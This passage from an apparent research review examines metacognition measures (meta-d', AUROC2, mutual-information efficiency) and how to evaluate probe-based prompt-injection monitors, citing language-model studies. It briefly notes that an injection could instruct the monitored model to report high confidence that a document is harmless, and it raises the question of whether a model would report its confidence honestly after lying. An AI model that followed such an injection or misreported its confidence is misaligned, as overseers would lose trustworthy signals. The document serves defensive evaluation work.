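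A test of an injection monitor could use attacks, clean versions of the same documents, and harmless look-alikes, all from sources absent from the probe's training data. The probe would make the first-level decision at a fixed threshold. The monitored model would then see that decision, but not the probe's score, and rate how likely the decision is to be correct. A second probe, trained on different data or another layer, could give its own rating for comparison. The model's rating is vulnerable to manipulation because an injection could include an instruction to report high confidence that the document is harmless.

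The test needs enough wrong decisions to be informative. At a d' of 2 and a neutral criterion, 400 cases would produce about 63 wrong decisions. The evaluator should also check whether the rating separates correct alarms from false ones among cases with nearly the same probe score. If it does, the rating contains information that the score lacks. A classifier that combines the two should then make better first-level decisions, which may be more useful than a separate confidence rating.

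Alarms and non-alarms need separate analyses. In *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, Maniscalco and Lau provide a version of meta-d' for each response. Separate analyses matter most when attacks are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of attacks, flags 1% of harmless cases and screens a million cases, of which 1,000 are attacks. If it gives low confidence to every alarm and high confidence to everything else, its AUROC2 is 0.997, because nearly all its errors are false alarms. But since every alarm gets the same confidence, the operator can't use it to decide which alarms to believe.

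No published study appears to have applied meta-d' to probes for injection, deception or evaluation awareness. *AgentDecept*, for example, reports AUROC and hit rates at fixed false-alarm rates. Even the concept-injection experiments, which asked models about their own activations, scored only whether the models detected the injection.

### What studies of language models have measured

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) follows the psychologists' method most closely. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the" from it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the sentiment task and 10,000 in each of the other two. The table shows five of the nine results.

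| Model | Task | d' | meta-d' | Ratio | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sentiment | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | Speech or writing | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | Missing "the" | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek | Sentiment | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Mistral | Speech or writing | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

All nine ratios were below 1, ranging from 0.65 to 0.90. GPT-5's ratio hardly changed between tasks, while its AUROC2 rose and fell with d'. Across all nine results, the rank correlation between AUROC2 and d' was 0.9. The two measures rank the models in the last two rows differently. DeepSeek has the higher AUROC2 on its easier task, but Mistral has the higher ratio, meaning it uses more of the evidence available to it.

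Servajean and Servajean also ran the tasks with prompts that described one of the two answers as high-risk. GPT-5's criterion shifted against that answer in every task. In the speech-or-writing task, it moved from −1.21 to +1.00 when the prompt switched which answer was high-risk. But d' also changed in a few comparisons, by up to 41%, so such prompts don't always change only the criterion.

The rating scale affects how informative a model's confidence is. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked models for answers and confidence ratings on general knowledge questions, maths problems and common misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, each of the six main models used just three values for 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68% of its answers but was right on only 79% of those. With a scale from 0 to 20, the reported meta-d'/d' was higher for every model. For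 LLaMA-4-Maverick, it rose from 0.82 to 0.89.

Dai and Wang's d' and meta-d' both describe how well confidence above a cut-off separates right answers from wrong ones, but they use different cut-offs. Neither measures how well a model distinguishes two kinds of question, so these ratios don't measure efficiency in the usual sense. The shorter scale may still produce better ratings, but comparing AUROC2 at the same accuracy would be stronger evidence.

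Cacioli explains that the problem arises with open-ended questions because a model that answers a trivia question does not choose between two responses, so there is no first-level d' to compare with meta-d'. If correct and incorrect answers replace the two kinds of case, d' and meta-d' come from the same table of correctness and confidence, and their ratio stays near 1. The remaining differences in the ratio between models closely followed the slope of the z-ROC, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

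Cacioli had used meta-d' in an earlier version of the study and replaced it with an information-based measure:

efficiency = information that confidence gives about correctness / uncertainty about correctness

Efficiency is the mutual information between confidence and correctness divided by the entropy of correctness. It is 0 if confidence carries no information about whether an answer is right, and 1 if confidence fully determines whether it is right. For the injection monitor in the example, confidence removes 0.11 of the 0.59 bits of uncertainty about correctness, an efficiency of 0.19 before any correction for sample size.

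Cacioli applied this measure to the three models from the temperature experiment and to a fourth, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as its confidence. On TriviaQA, at a temperature of 1.0, efficiency ranged from 0.15 for Gemma-2 to 0.30 for the base version of Llama-3. Keeping only the most confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0% for the Llama base model, but only from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma-2. Ranking the four models by efficiency gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy gain, though a perfect match would occur by chance 1 time in 24.

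An earlier version of the study reported that the least accurate models had the most informative confidence. That result disappeared after Cacioli found that the automatic scorer had rejected many correct answers, especially long ones. Rescoring raised Mistral's accuracy from 42.7% to 56.0% and lowered its efficiency from 0.33 to 0.21. Labelling errors can therefore distort confidence measures as badly as they distort d' and c.

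All three studies test models on factual questions, maths problems or simple judgments about text. Their results do not show that a model can tell when it has missed an injection, or that it would report its confidence honestly after lying.

### Problems with the ratio, and alternatives

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures using data from people who made two-choice visual judgments. An ideal measure would stay the same when the task becomes easier. Between the hardest and easiest conditions, meta-d' rose by an average of 2.5 standard deviations and AUROC2 by 2.3, while the ratio fell by 0.2. The ratio also rose by about 0.3 standard deviations when Rahnev recoded the ratings towards higher confidence. The ratio therefore depends much less on performance than the other two measures do, but both performance and confidence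 bias still affect it.

The ratio is unstable when d' is small because d' is the denominator. Rahnev recommends tasks with a d' above 1. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to use the section sign, and the best probe for it had a median d' of 0.59. If an evaluator measured a d' of 0.6 with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 1.0, a meta-d' of 0.6 could mean a ratio anywhere from 0.6 to 3.

Response bias had little effect on any of the measures, but Rahnev could test this with only ten people. Monitors for rare attacks are also far more biased towards one answer than most people in experiments. Rahnev excluded anyone who gave the same answer in more than 85% of trials, because their results can be unstable. A monitor that flags 2% of its traffic gives the same answer 98% of the time, which is over that limit, so its evaluation needs a more balanced set of cases.

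Even a precise ratio can be hard to interpret. Fleming and Lau take a ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of the evidence is lost between the decision and the confidence rating. Rahnev warns against assuming such a loss, because confidence cut-offs that vary from case to case can also change the ratio. Mixing easy and hard cases can inflate it, which is a risk for any test set that contains both obvious and well-hidden injections.

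Rahnev found no measure clearly better than the ratio and still recommends it as a default, with a second measure as a check. One candidate for the second measure is meta-noise, which comes from a model in which random noise affects the confidence rating but not the decision. Meta-noise also assumes normally distributed evidence, so it would not solve the problem of unequal spread in probe scores.

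Information-based measures avoid that assumption. *Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) proposed the mutual information between correctness and confidence, and two normalised versions to measure efficiency. Cacioli's measure belongs to this family. It doesn't assume normal distributions or require a choice between two answers, but it still rises with d' for an ideal observer, and it ranked Cacioli's four models in the same order as AUROC2. An evaluator who uses it to compare two monitors should therefore match their first-level performance, or compare each with an ideal observer that has the same d' and c.
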